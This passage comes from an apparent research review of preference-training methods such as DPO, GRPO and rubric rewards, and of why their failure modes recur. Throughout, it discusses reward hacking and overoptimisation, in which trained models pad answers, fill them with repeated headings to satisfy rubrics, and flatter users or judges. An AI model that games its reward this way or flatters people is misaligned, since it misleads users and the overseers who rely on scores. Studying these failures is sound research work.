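Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make the reward harder to exploit by changing it at every step. They randomly remove a fraction $f$ of the rubric's items and score the answers on the rest:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}, \qquad m_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

This is the usual weighted share of items met, except that $m_j$ is 1 if item $j$ remains and 0 otherwise. All answers to a prompt share the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. A stock opening that satisfies "well-organised" now earns credit only on the steps that include that item.

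To measure exploitation, the researchers graded answers on separate benchmarks every 20 steps with two judges. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, gave the gold score. A constant bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole curve, so the sign of exploitation is a gold score that falls while the proxy score rises. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on medical rubrics without dropout, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72% and the gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points.

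The table gives results for that model size. The late scores and gaps are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Items dropped | Medical: peak gold | Medical: late gold | Medical: late gap | Science: peak gold | Science: late gold | Science: late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.7 | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 |

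Dropout hardly changed the peak score in medicine, but it slowed the decline that followed. In science, the gold score still fell 18.0 and 16.4 points from its peak in the two runs with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Each condition was run only once, so the smaller differences in the medical results are uncertain.

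Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three items state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that removes similar items together, which improved the gold score further in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

The idea has a precedent in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which reported that drawing one of 16 principles at random for each comparison made its preference model notably more robust than using the same principle throughout. Yang and colleagues cite Gao and Mahmoud, but not that paper.

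### Better judges and better rubrics

Stronger judges reduce the problem. They had less position bias in Lee's experiments, and in Mahmoud's they kept the rate of false credit from rising. With the strong verifier, overall quality also fell less than half as much in medicine, and by 0.31 points instead of 1.65 in science. Even in science, though, when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the trained model to the original on only 37.6% of prompts.

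This panel may be too harsh. Mahmoud and colleagues checked its members against human experts on individual rubric items, but not on overall preferences. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving to the end, while the one trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain. But 76% of HealthBench's weight is on the presence of content, so a rising score does not rule out padding.

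Better rubrics would have to cover what the current ones omit. Dropout cannot do this because it only samples from the existing items, so a fault that no item mentions still does not lower the score. Developers can add items that penalise known faults, as at least one project has done, but it is far easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it might mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues leave penalties and a different balance of weights to future work. Changing the weights can also make results worse. When Yang and colleagues tested an existing scheme that gives more weight to the items on which a group's answers differ most, the late gold score in medicine was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% when they left the rubric unchanged.

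## Technical reasons the same failures return

These failures could return for two technical reasons. The first is that a new algorithm usually changes the loss but keeps the conditions that cause the failures: imperfect judgments, data that cover few of the possible answers, and pressure to raise a score as far as possible. The second is that the failures only look alike, and different methods produce them in different ways. Better data and better judges should help every method if the causes are shared, but a fix for one method may do nothing for the next if they aren't. The evidence for the first explanation is strongest for flattery, while the long answers from models trained with GRPO or on-policy distillation fit the second better.

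### What each change of method kept

The table shows how each change of method affected the three conditions.

| Change | Judgments | Coverage of possible answers | Optimisation pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels to AI feedback | Replaced: a model applies written principles | Kept | Kept |
| PPO to DPO | Kept | Kept, but training no longer samples new answers | Kept, through an implicit reward |
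| DPO to IPO | Kept | Kept | Reduced by a fixed target margin |
| DPO to KTO | Single labels in place of pairs | Kept | Kept |
| DPO to SimPO | Kept | Kept | Kept, without a reference model |
| PPO to GRPO | Kept | Kept | Kept, without a value network |
| Reward model to RLVR | Replaced: a program checks answers | Widened: the program can check any answer | Kept |
| Reward model to rubric rewards | Replaced: a judge applies a checklist | Widened, within what the checklist mentions | Kept |
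| Reward to on-policy distillation | Replaced: a teacher's probabilities | The teacher scores any answer, familiar or not | Kept |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPO still depends on the quality and coverage of its preference data and may inherit their biases. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about SLiC-HF and RRHF, a similar method that ranks several answers at once. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that GRPO still samples from the policy and still needs a reward from a reward model or a program. With AI feedback, the model's behaviour comes to depend on the quality of the written principles, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

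Some of DPO's relatives differ from it in only one term. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, replaced the reference model in DPO's derivation with a general prior $\zeta$, a distribution near which the policy should stay:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\zeta(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\zeta(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

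Setting $\zeta = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives DPO. The length-regularised loss R-DPO has a prior proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\alpha|y|/\beta}$, in the notation used earlier. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, every 100 extra tokens make an answer about 22,000 times less likely under this prior. SimPO also fits the formula, but its prior contains the policy itself. The derivation assumes a fixed prior, so it does not apply to SimPO. All these variants keep the Bradley-Terry model and the same recorded pairs.

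If the first explanation is right, failures rooted in the judgments should persist when the loss changes but respond to a change of judge or data. Much of the evidence fits this prediction. The bias towards long answers persisted after the move from PPO to DPO, and AI labels lengthened summaries about as much as human labels did. In rubric training, a stronger verifier kept the rate of false credit from rising, even though the algorithm stayed the same.

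Coverage has a formal definition. If $\mu$ is the distribution of answers in the data, Raheja and Pochhi say that coverage is global when a single constant $C$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right] \le C$$

for every policy $\pi$, and partial when the bound holds only for the best policy. Suppose answers A, B and C make up 50%, 49.9% and 0.1% of the data, and A is the best. A policy that always gives A has a value of 2, while one that always gives C has a value of 1,000. If C never appears in the data, the second value is infinite. Raheja and Pochhi report an earlier theorem that DPO and IPO need global coverage to reach the best policy, while PPO needs only partial coverage because it can explore. But PPO's exploration brings in no new human judgments. The reward model that scores the new answers has learned from the same limited comparisons.

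Raheja and Pochhi go further and argue that specific combinations of design choices predict specific failures. They attribute likelihood displacement to the limits of offline data, yet a form of it also occurs in GRPO, which trains on answers the model generates itself. They attribute the loss of variety to overly strong KL penalties. Kirk and Yue found less variety with a stronger penalty, but entropy also collapsed in RLVR runs with no penalty, and Raheja and Pochhi blame the extreme case, preference collapse, on leaving the penalty out. The design choices a method keeps from earlier ones help explain why failures persist, but they are less reliable for predicting which failures will appear.

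### Controlled comparisons of the losses

If the loss matters less than the rest of the training setup, changing only the loss should have little effect. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested this with about 240 training runs in a single codebase that implements 51 methods. Li compared eight of the methods on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but ran the three reinforcement learning methods only at the two smallest sizes. Li trained the models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the table gives their accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

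| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| GRPO, token-level version | 32.5% | 58.0% | – |

SimPO went from worst to best as the models grew. The results at 3 billion parameters are hard to compare with the others because they depended mostly on formatting. The starting model scored 62.9% under lenient marking but only 10.7% when the answer had to be in the expected format.

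Li then trained 20 versions of DPO, including the original, five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, at least one false positive is more likely than not (62% if the tests are independent). Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, lowering the p-value threshold to 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Without the correction, ORPO's 4.1-point gain (p = 0.013) and DPO-Positive's 3.9-point gain (p = 0.019) would have counted as significant.

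The result therefore does not show that the variants are equal. Li states that five runs per variant give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but a test that failed to confirm a four-point lead could easily miss smaller ones. Li also used default settings for each variant. SimPO's were $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, so its target was a gap of 5 between the average log-probabilities per token of the two answers. At that gap, each token of the preferred answer would be about 150 times as likely, on average, as each token of the rejected one. Such a large target may have contributed to SimPO's poor result, though the same settings gave the best result at 7 billion parameters.

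Li concludes that the choice of loss changes accuracy by about 1 point, sampling new answers during training by 9, the broader type of training by about 10, and model scale by about 50. The 1-point figure matches the 1.2-point spread between DPO, IPO and KTO at 1.5 billion parameters in the original runs. In corrected runs the spread was 3.2 points, or 13.6 with SimPO included. Most of the 50-point difference comes from the starting models, whose own accuracy rose by 56 points between the smallest and the largest. Scale still ranks far above the choice of loss despite these problems, but the 50-to-1 ratio does not hold.

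Li made the corrected runs after finding a bug in how the software handled random seeds, which researchers change between runs to see how much results vary by chance. The software did not pass the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data, so that component used its default seed every time. As a result, three DPO runs with different seeds were identical, and each scored 51.18%. With the bug fixed, the three seeds gave 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, but the ranking of the five methods Li retrained stayed the same. The bug also affected the study of 20 variants, in which 12 variants each ended with the same loss for all five seeds. These identical losses are hard to reconcile with the varying accuracy Li reports for every variant, which leaves the significance tests in some doubt.

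In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) avoided one of the objections to Li's study by tuning carefully. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each of eight methods. They also trained every method in the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. ORPO normally combines these stages, and separating them raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90% and 93%. The researchers conclude that most of the advantages reported for newer methods disappear after tuning.

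The choice between pairwise and pointwise losses still mattered. Pairwise losses, such as those of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Pointwise losses raise the good answer's score and lower the bad one's separately. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the four pairwise methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the four pointwise ones 13.5% to 17.3%. If the type of loss made no difference, the pairwise methods would take the top four places by chance one time in 70 (p = 0.014). The groups differed little on easy summaries or with a 3-billion-parameter model on harder tasks. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training uses some of a model's capacity to move all the scores for a prompt up or down together, which hurts most when the task is moderately difficult.

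Both studies measure task performance, so they support the first explanation only indirectly. Two methods can reach the same accuracy even if one produces a model that flatters users and the other a model that repeats itself. Pairwise losses ignore changes that affect both answers equally, which may explain their higher scores. The same property also lets DPO improve its loss while the preferred answer becomes less likely. A ranking by win rate would favour pairwise losses without revealing that risk.

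Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did measure a failure in a third comparison, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO, then tested them on a different kind of text from the one the human preferences covered. In one test, the preferences covered Reddit summaries and the target was news summaries. With the Llama model trained on Reddit data alone, win rates on news were 35% for ORPO, 38% for DPO, 51% for KTO and 59% for GRPO. The researchers then made artificial preference pairs for the news articles, always marking a larger model's summary as better than the original. Training on those pairs raised the win rates of the same four methods to between 79% and 83%, but it also caused mode collapse, a severe loss of variety. Changing the data affected both performance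 and a known failure, as expected under the first explanation.

### Similar symptoms with different causes

The argument for different causes is clearest for overoptimisation. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how PPO exploits a reward model. They trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training answers, and called an answer unsupported if it contained any token that this model gave almost no probability.

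The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter gold model label 30,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models on them. During PPO training, they compared the policy's answers with the starting model's and checked whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. The proxy agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons when the answers were supported and 58.1% when they were not, where guessing would give 50%. This gap of 18 points shrank to 9 and 16 points in two repeats. As training went on, the policy also produced more unsupported answers, which the proxy judged less accurately.

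Their remedy, BSPO, makes PPO's value network assign the lowest possible value to any unsupported token. With proxies of three sizes, the gold score kept rising under BSPO, while most of the five comparison methods overoptimised. This is better evidence of the cause than the accuracy figures alone, because removing the unfamiliar answers also removed the decline. Answers from plain PPO approached the maximum length, while those from BSPO stayed moderate even though BSPO has no term for length. Some of the growth in length under PPO therefore probably has the same source as overoptimisation.

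Dai and colleagues argue that DPO overoptimises in a different way, by overfitting to the training pairs. It never uses a reward model to score new answers, so it has no reward-model errors to exploit. In their tests, DPO's answers beat those of the overoptimised PPO model 62% of the time but beat BSPO's only 26% of the time. These tests compared finished models, so they cannot show why DPO deteriorates when it does.

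Ordinary overfitting also doesn't fully explain DPO's behaviour. In the 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, models with a wide KL budget began to deteriorate before they had seen any preference pair twice. Dai and colleagues themselves cite a report that DPO can favour answers outside its training data, which is closer to how PPO fails.

Rafailov and colleagues wrote that the underlying causes in PPO and DPO "may be distinct". They contrast the reward model's misjudgments under PPO with DPO's under-constrained loss. In DPO, the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward, so an error in the reward for an unseen answer directly changes how often the model gives that answer.

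The same paper points to a possible shared cause for the length problem in DPO and RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues found that answer length predicted DPO's implicit reward on new prompts better in smaller models and under tighter KL limits. They suggest that a model with little capacity relies on simple features, as the separate reward models in RLHF did when their scores tracked length.

The two explanations are compatible because they describe different stages of the same process. Too few comparisons leave most answers unjudged under both PPO and DPO, and the algorithm determines what happens to those answers. More varied comparisons should help both methods. BSPO, however, works through a value network, which DPO lacks. A remedy for DPO has to constrain the unseen answers some other way. One proposal, HyPO, described by Raheja and Pochhi, adds a KL penalty measured on answers that the policy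 samples during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the earlier example with two contradictory judgments and a third, unseen answer, three different policies had the same DPO loss of 0.693. The KL term that HyPO adds is 0 for the policy that matches the reference model, 0.41 for the one that excludes the unseen answer, and 1.04 for the one that gives it 99% of the time. HyPO's total loss is therefore lowest for the first policy, but computing it requires sampling from the policy during training, which DPO avoids.

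### Failures by method

The grid compares the cause of each failure with its cause in PPO-based RLHF or, for likelihood displacement, in DPO. "Untested" means that the studies discussed so far either did not look for the failure in that method or did not isolate its cause, so it is not evidence that the method is safe.

Some entries need qualification. DPO's length problem comes partly from biased data, the old cause, and partly from a new one, a reward summed over tokens. The entries for variety in DPO and IPO are based on the mathematics of their optimal policies. Likelihood displacement is listed as having the same cause in GRPO as in DPO because penalising a wrong answer also lowers the probability of similar good answers. Overoptimisation in on-policy distillation is listed as having the same cause because the teacher's probabilities act as an imperfect reward, though the resulting loops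 and missing endings have causes of their own. The GRPO row covers only training with verifiable rewards.

| Method | Overoptimisation | Overlong answers | Likelihood displacement | Loss of variety | Flattery and pleasing the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based RLHF | Basis for comparison | Basis for comparison | Untested | Basis for comparison | Basis for comparison |
| RLAIF | Same cause | Same cause (probable) | Untested | Untested | Same cause |
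| DPO | New cause | Same cause and a new one | Basis for comparison | Same cause | Untested |
| IPO | New cause, as in DPO | Untested | Same cause | Same cause, weaker effect | Untested |
| KTO | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| SimPO | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| GRPO with RLVR | Same cause | New cause | Same cause | New cause | Untested |
| Rubric rewards | Same cause | Same cause (probable) | Untested | Untested | Same cause |
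| On-policy distillation | Same cause | New causes | Untested | Untested | Untested |

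## How research habits let earlier findings drop out of sight

Shared causes can explain why a fault comes back, but not why researchers describe it as new. That depends partly on what they measure when they introduce a method. A paper that compares only win rates leaves later researchers no record of side effects. Other findings were published, but in an appendix, in tuning advice or under a different name, where few people would look for them.

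### What the introducing papers measured

The table covers four papers that present or test a new method for training language models on preferences: Rafailov and colleagues on DPO, Lee and colleagues on RLAIF, Ethayarajh and colleagues on KTO, and Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) on SimPO. The entries follow revised versions of the papers, so some measurements may have been added after the method was first published.

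| Method | Answer length | KL divergence | Probability of preferred answers | Variety | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Not reported | Reported for one task of three | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| RLAIF | Reported, with corrected win rates | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| KTO | Reported | Not reported | A warning, without measurements | Not reported | Not reported |
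| SimPO | Reported | Reported, on preferred answers | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |

DPO, RLAIF, KTO and SimPO did not measure variety or sycophancy. The omission is partly excusable for DPO and RLAIF, which came out before Kirk's study of variety and Sharma's study of sycophancy appeared in October 2023. KTO and SimPO followed in 2024 and could have reused the measures from those studies.

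SimPO has the fullest record. Its one weakness is that Meng and colleagues measured KL divergence on preferred answers from held-out data, instead of averaging over the policy's own answers, as the usual definition does. Their figure can therefore miss probability that moves to answers outside the data.

The papers on IPO and GRPO used different kinds of experiment. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes IPO's evidence as a synthetic bandit experiment, which is a choice among a few fixed options. Such an experiment shows the probability of every option but produces no text that could be measured for length or flattery. When Meng and colleagues later trained language models with IPO, IPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four of their setups. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, concentrated on mathematics,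 but it included an early report of the pass@$k$ pattern that researchers now associate with lost variety.

### Problems the researchers had already noticed

Researchers may know about a problem even when they don't report a measurement of it. Rafailov and colleagues gave no answer lengths for DPO, but they knew that their judge, GPT-4, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When they added a request for concision to the judge's instructions, DPO's win rate against PPO rose from 47% to 54%, closer to the 58% that human judges gave it.

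Their instructions for judging dialogue included no such request. In one appendix example, a user asks for help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. The DPO model's answer ran to the length limit and wrongly described African Americans as the dominant ethnic group in the United States at the time. The reply in the dataset briefly asked what the user wanted to write about. GPT-4 chose the DPO answer because it was more detailed.

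Rafailov and colleagues wrote that the KL constraint preserves variety, but they did not test whether it did so under DPO. In their closing discussion they asked whether a slight late drop in DPO's win rate was a case of overoptimisation, but they did not cite Gao's scaling laws, published seven months earlier. Rafailov returned to the question about a year later, in 2024, using Gao's formulas.

"Direct Preference Optimization", the paper that introduced DPO, described a problem closely related to likelihood displacement. One of its comparison methods raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting. This method produced summaries that repeated "when" dozens of times, which the paper attributed to lowering probabilities without limit. The paper used this result to justify DPO's weighting, but did not report what happened to the probability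 of preferred answers under DPO itself.

Lee and colleagues noticed that, after reinforcement learning, summaries often ended in stray full stops or spaces, possibly because of reward hacking. They removed these symbols before showing the summaries to human evaluators. That was sensible for comparing content, but as a result the published win rates don't reflect the fault.

They mention another finding in a single sentence of the dataset description. They had also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully beat the supervised model after correction for length, so any apparent gain on that data may have come from longer answers. The effect of the correction depended on the task. In helpful dialogue, it lowered RLAIF's win rate only from 63% to 61%, and in harmless dialogue it raised the share of harmless answers from 88% to 91%.

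Ethayarajh and colleagues warn about likelihood displacement in the KTO paper's advice on learning rates. If the rate is too high, they write, the implied rewards of good and bad answers both decline, which means good answers have become less likely. They also show that DPO made answers much longer when applied without supervised fine-tuning first, while KTO kept the length roughly the same. Park and colleagues presented their study as the first on length in DPO. Someone looking for earlier work on that subject would have little reason to open a paper on KTO.

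### How headline scores concealed faults

Papers on preference learning usually lead with a win rate from an AI judge, but a model can have a high win rate even when training has seriously damaged its other abilities. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with several methods and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions, and on six other benchmarks.

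| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Average of six other benchmarks | GSM8K (one of the six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| After DPO | 40.3% | 65.9% | 49.8% |
| After SimPO | 44.7% | 65.3% | 50.7% |

DPO lowered the model's score on school mathematics by 19 points, but the average across the six benchmarks fell by only one point because scores for truthfulness and some other tasks rose. The individual scores are in an appendix. Meng and colleagues did discuss the drop in mathematics, and connected it to the earlier finding by Pal and colleagues that preferred answers can become less likely. They also mentioned other possible causes, including the training data and a mismatch with the benchmark's prompt format.

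Answer length distorted the win rate itself. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote, and it tends to favour the longer answer. In 2024 Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues published a correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

$$p(\text{win} \mid x) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

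Here $\Delta$ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, $\theta$ is the model's general advantage, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ weight length and difficulty. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. Suppose a model is no better than the baseline ($\theta = 0$), its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and $\phi = 0.5$. If we ignore difficulty, its raw win rate is 59% and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

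When Dubois and colleagues told a GPT-4 model to be brief or verbose, its raw win rate ranged from 23% to 64%, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 42% to 52%. Controlling for length also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Lee and colleagues had already used a similar regression on length for RLAIF, and credited the approach to OpenAI's 2020 study of summaries.

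The correction changed which methods looked best. The table shows four of the nine methods that Meng and colleagues compared on an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Like SimPO, CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) uses no reference model, but it does not divide log-probabilities by length. R-DPO is Park's length-regularised version of DPO. Arena-Hard had no correction for length at the time.

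| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 34.8% (1st) | 32.1% (1st) | 21.0% (2nd) |
| CPO | 28.8% (2nd) | 23.8% (8th) | 22.6% (1st) |
| DPO | 24.9% (joint 3rd) | 26.8% (3rd) | 16.3% (7th) |
| R-DPO | 24.5% (7th) | 27.3% (2nd) | 16.1% (9th) |

CPO dropped from second place to eighth, while R-DPO rose from seventh to second. Some of these places depend on differences smaller than the sampling error, which is about 1.5 points with 805 instructions, but CPO's five-point loss is too large for sampling error to explain. On Arena-Hard, CPO came first, and Meng and colleagues found that its answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. R-DPO, which was designed to prevent long answers, came last, so a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have rejected it.

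SimPO's lead over DPO also shrank, from 9.9 points to 5.3. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length, because its length-controlled win rate is "consistently" higher than its raw one. That holds in three of their four setups, but in this one the raw win rate is higher. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's answers were up to 26% longer than DPO's.

Controlling for length does not remove a judge's other preferences. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained with SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for a version of GPT-4 Turbo and 40.5% for Claude 3 Opus, but the same Gemma model ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena.

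Using an AI judge can hide real differences between methods as well as create false ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues had human judges and GPT-4 compare answers from KTO and DPO models with the reference answers in a dataset. The human judges preferred KTO's answers to the reference answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 preferred them 65.2% and 60.0% of the time, and that difference was not significant.

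### Younger reference lists

Researchers may also miss earlier findings because they mostly read recent papers. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta et al., 2023) examined about 71,500 papers on natural language processing (NLP) and found a pattern it calls "citational amnesia". About 62% of the works cited were at most five years old, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. The median age of references rose from 1990 to 2014 and then started to fall.

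Nguyen and Eger replied in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (January 2024), analysing the references of about 300,000 preprints in 15 fields. The mean age of references also fell in artificial intelligence as a whole, from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022, so the trend was not limited to NLP. They attributed the decline to new knowledge arriving ever faster in these fields, not to a bias against old work.

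Simple arithmetic supports part of their case. Suppose the number of papers doubles every $T$ years and researchers cite all earlier papers with equal probability. The mean age of a reference is then

$$\frac{T}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,T$$

If a literature doubles in size every eight years, its papers have a mean age of 11.5 years. If it doubles every five years, the mean age is 7.2 years. Faster growth could therefore produce a fall of about the observed size even if nobody's reading habits changed.

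*Citation Amnesia*, by Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, gives evidence that growth in the number of papers does not fully explain the shift toward citing newer work. It covers about 240 million papers in 20 fields, published from 1980 to 2023. Many fields, including psychology, had begun to cite newer work, but the age of cited work fell furthest from its earlier peak in NLP (12.8%) and machine learning (5.5%). A decline remained after the researchers controlled for the number of papers.

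These studies fit the history of preference learning poorly, however, because the neglected papers are recent. The 2026 papers on long answers in on-policy distillation left out work by Singhal and Park from 2023 and 2024. A two- or three-year-old reference is younger than average for the field. The number of new papers is a more plausible cause than the age of the neglected ones, since nobody can read everything published on language models in even one year. Specialisation may matter too, because someone working on distillation has little reason to follow research on DPO.

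No known study measures how often researchers rediscover a fault because they had not read the earlier work. A missing citation doesn't prove that they hadn't read it, since they may have thought it irrelevant or run out of space. Researchers can also cite earlier work well in a fast-moving field. Deng's work on GRPO, for example, built directly on Razin's analysis of DPO.

### One fault under several names

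To find earlier work on a problem, a researcher has to know what it was called. Three common terms for the gap between a score and its purpose overlap but are not synonyms. Overoptimisation describes a curve, which researchers can see only by tracking both the proxy and a better measure during training. Reward hacking describes behaviour, such as padding an answer, that may be visible in a single output. Specification gaming, a term that DeepMind researchers popularised, means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended result, and it covers hand-written goals as well as learned rewards. One training run can fit all three descriptions. For example, if a rubric omits concision, a model can pad its answers to gain credit, and the better measure then falls while the rubric score rises.

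The four papers in the audit show how quickly terminology diverges. Rafailov and colleagues asked about "reward over-optimization". Lee and colleagues used "reward hacking" for low-quality text that a reward model scores highly, and wrote separately that a reward model goes "stale" as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model learned from. Gao attributed most of the decline in quality to this second problem, but Lee and colleagues do not cite Gao. Meng and colleagues wrote of "length exploitation" and of a model that achieves a low loss but degenerates.

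Likelihood displacement had no settled name until Razin and colleagues gave it one in late 2024. Ethayarajh and colleagues described falling implied rewards, and Meng and colleagues described a training loss that fails to raise the likelihood of preferred answers. Also in 2024, Shi and colleagues studied the subject under the name likelihood over-optimisation, which is easily confused with the effect that Gao measured. Loss of variety has also been called mode collapse, preference collapse, entropy collapse and narrowing of pass@$k$.

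Some of these distinctions are useful. Entropy can collapse while finished answers remain varied, and a model that never learned the right end token needs a different fix from one that pads its answers. A single label would help people find related work, but it could also lead them to assume a shared cause that doesn't exist.

### Precedents in image generation and deep reinforcement learning

Like preference learning, research on generative adversarial networks (GANs) produced many variants of a method without establishing which ones help. A GAN creates images by training a generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real pictures. After the first GAN in 2014, researchers proposed a long series of modified losses. In 2017, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared several in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, giving each a large tuning budget. Most reached similar scores with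 enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently beat the non-saturating loss from the original paper. Li's comparison of 20 DPO variants had a similar outcome.

Lucic and colleagues also warned that a generator could do very well on the main score for GANs, which compares statistics of generated and real images, by memorising its training images. As with AI-judged win rates, a fault could persist because the standard measure did not penalise it.

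Unequal tuning can make a new method look better than it is. Meng and colleagues say that earlier work may have underestimated this problem, and they tuned every method they compared, but the search ranges they list allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. The larger search range alone cannot explain SimPO's lead, because R-DPO also had 48 combinations and scored lower.

Deep reinforcement learning had a related problem with repeatability. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, also from 2017, Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages were so far apart that a reader could have taken them for results from different algorithms. Separate implementations of the same algorithm also gave different results.

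The KTO and SimPO papers report comparable tests on GSM8K. In both, the models were 7-billion-parameter Mistral models that had gone through nearly the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by one pass over the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback.

| Source of the results | Before preference training | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | 39.0% | 40.0% | 53.5% | 36.5% |
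| Meng and colleagues | 28.1% | 21.8% | 38.5% | 42.2% |

In the first set of results, KTO is 17 points ahead of ORPO and DPO doesn't lower the model's score. In the second, ORPO is ahead of KTO and DPO lowers the score by six points. The two teams used different optimisers for KTO and gave the models different numbers of worked examples during the test, and Meng and colleagues tried more settings for ORPO. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. When results vary this much, a researcher who sees mathematics scores fall after DPO can't easily tell whether the cause is a known fault in the method or a detail of the setup.

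### Will AI-assisted research help?

Language models could make earlier findings easier to recover. A keyword search for "overoptimisation" will not find a paragraph on stale reward models, but a model that reads whole papers could match the two because they involve the same mechanism. It could also search appendices and tuning advice, where several of these findings appeared.

Models that write papers may make earlier findings even easier to overlook. If their papers overstate what is new, researchers will have to check more claims of novelty to find the original report of a fault.

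## How known faults passed release checks at OpenAI

A fault can reach users even when the developer's researchers know about it. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases. In April 2025, it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, 18 months after Sharma and colleagues had found the same fault in its earlier models. From November 2025, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often, and the company released GPT-5.5 after employees had noticed the habit in testing.

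### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

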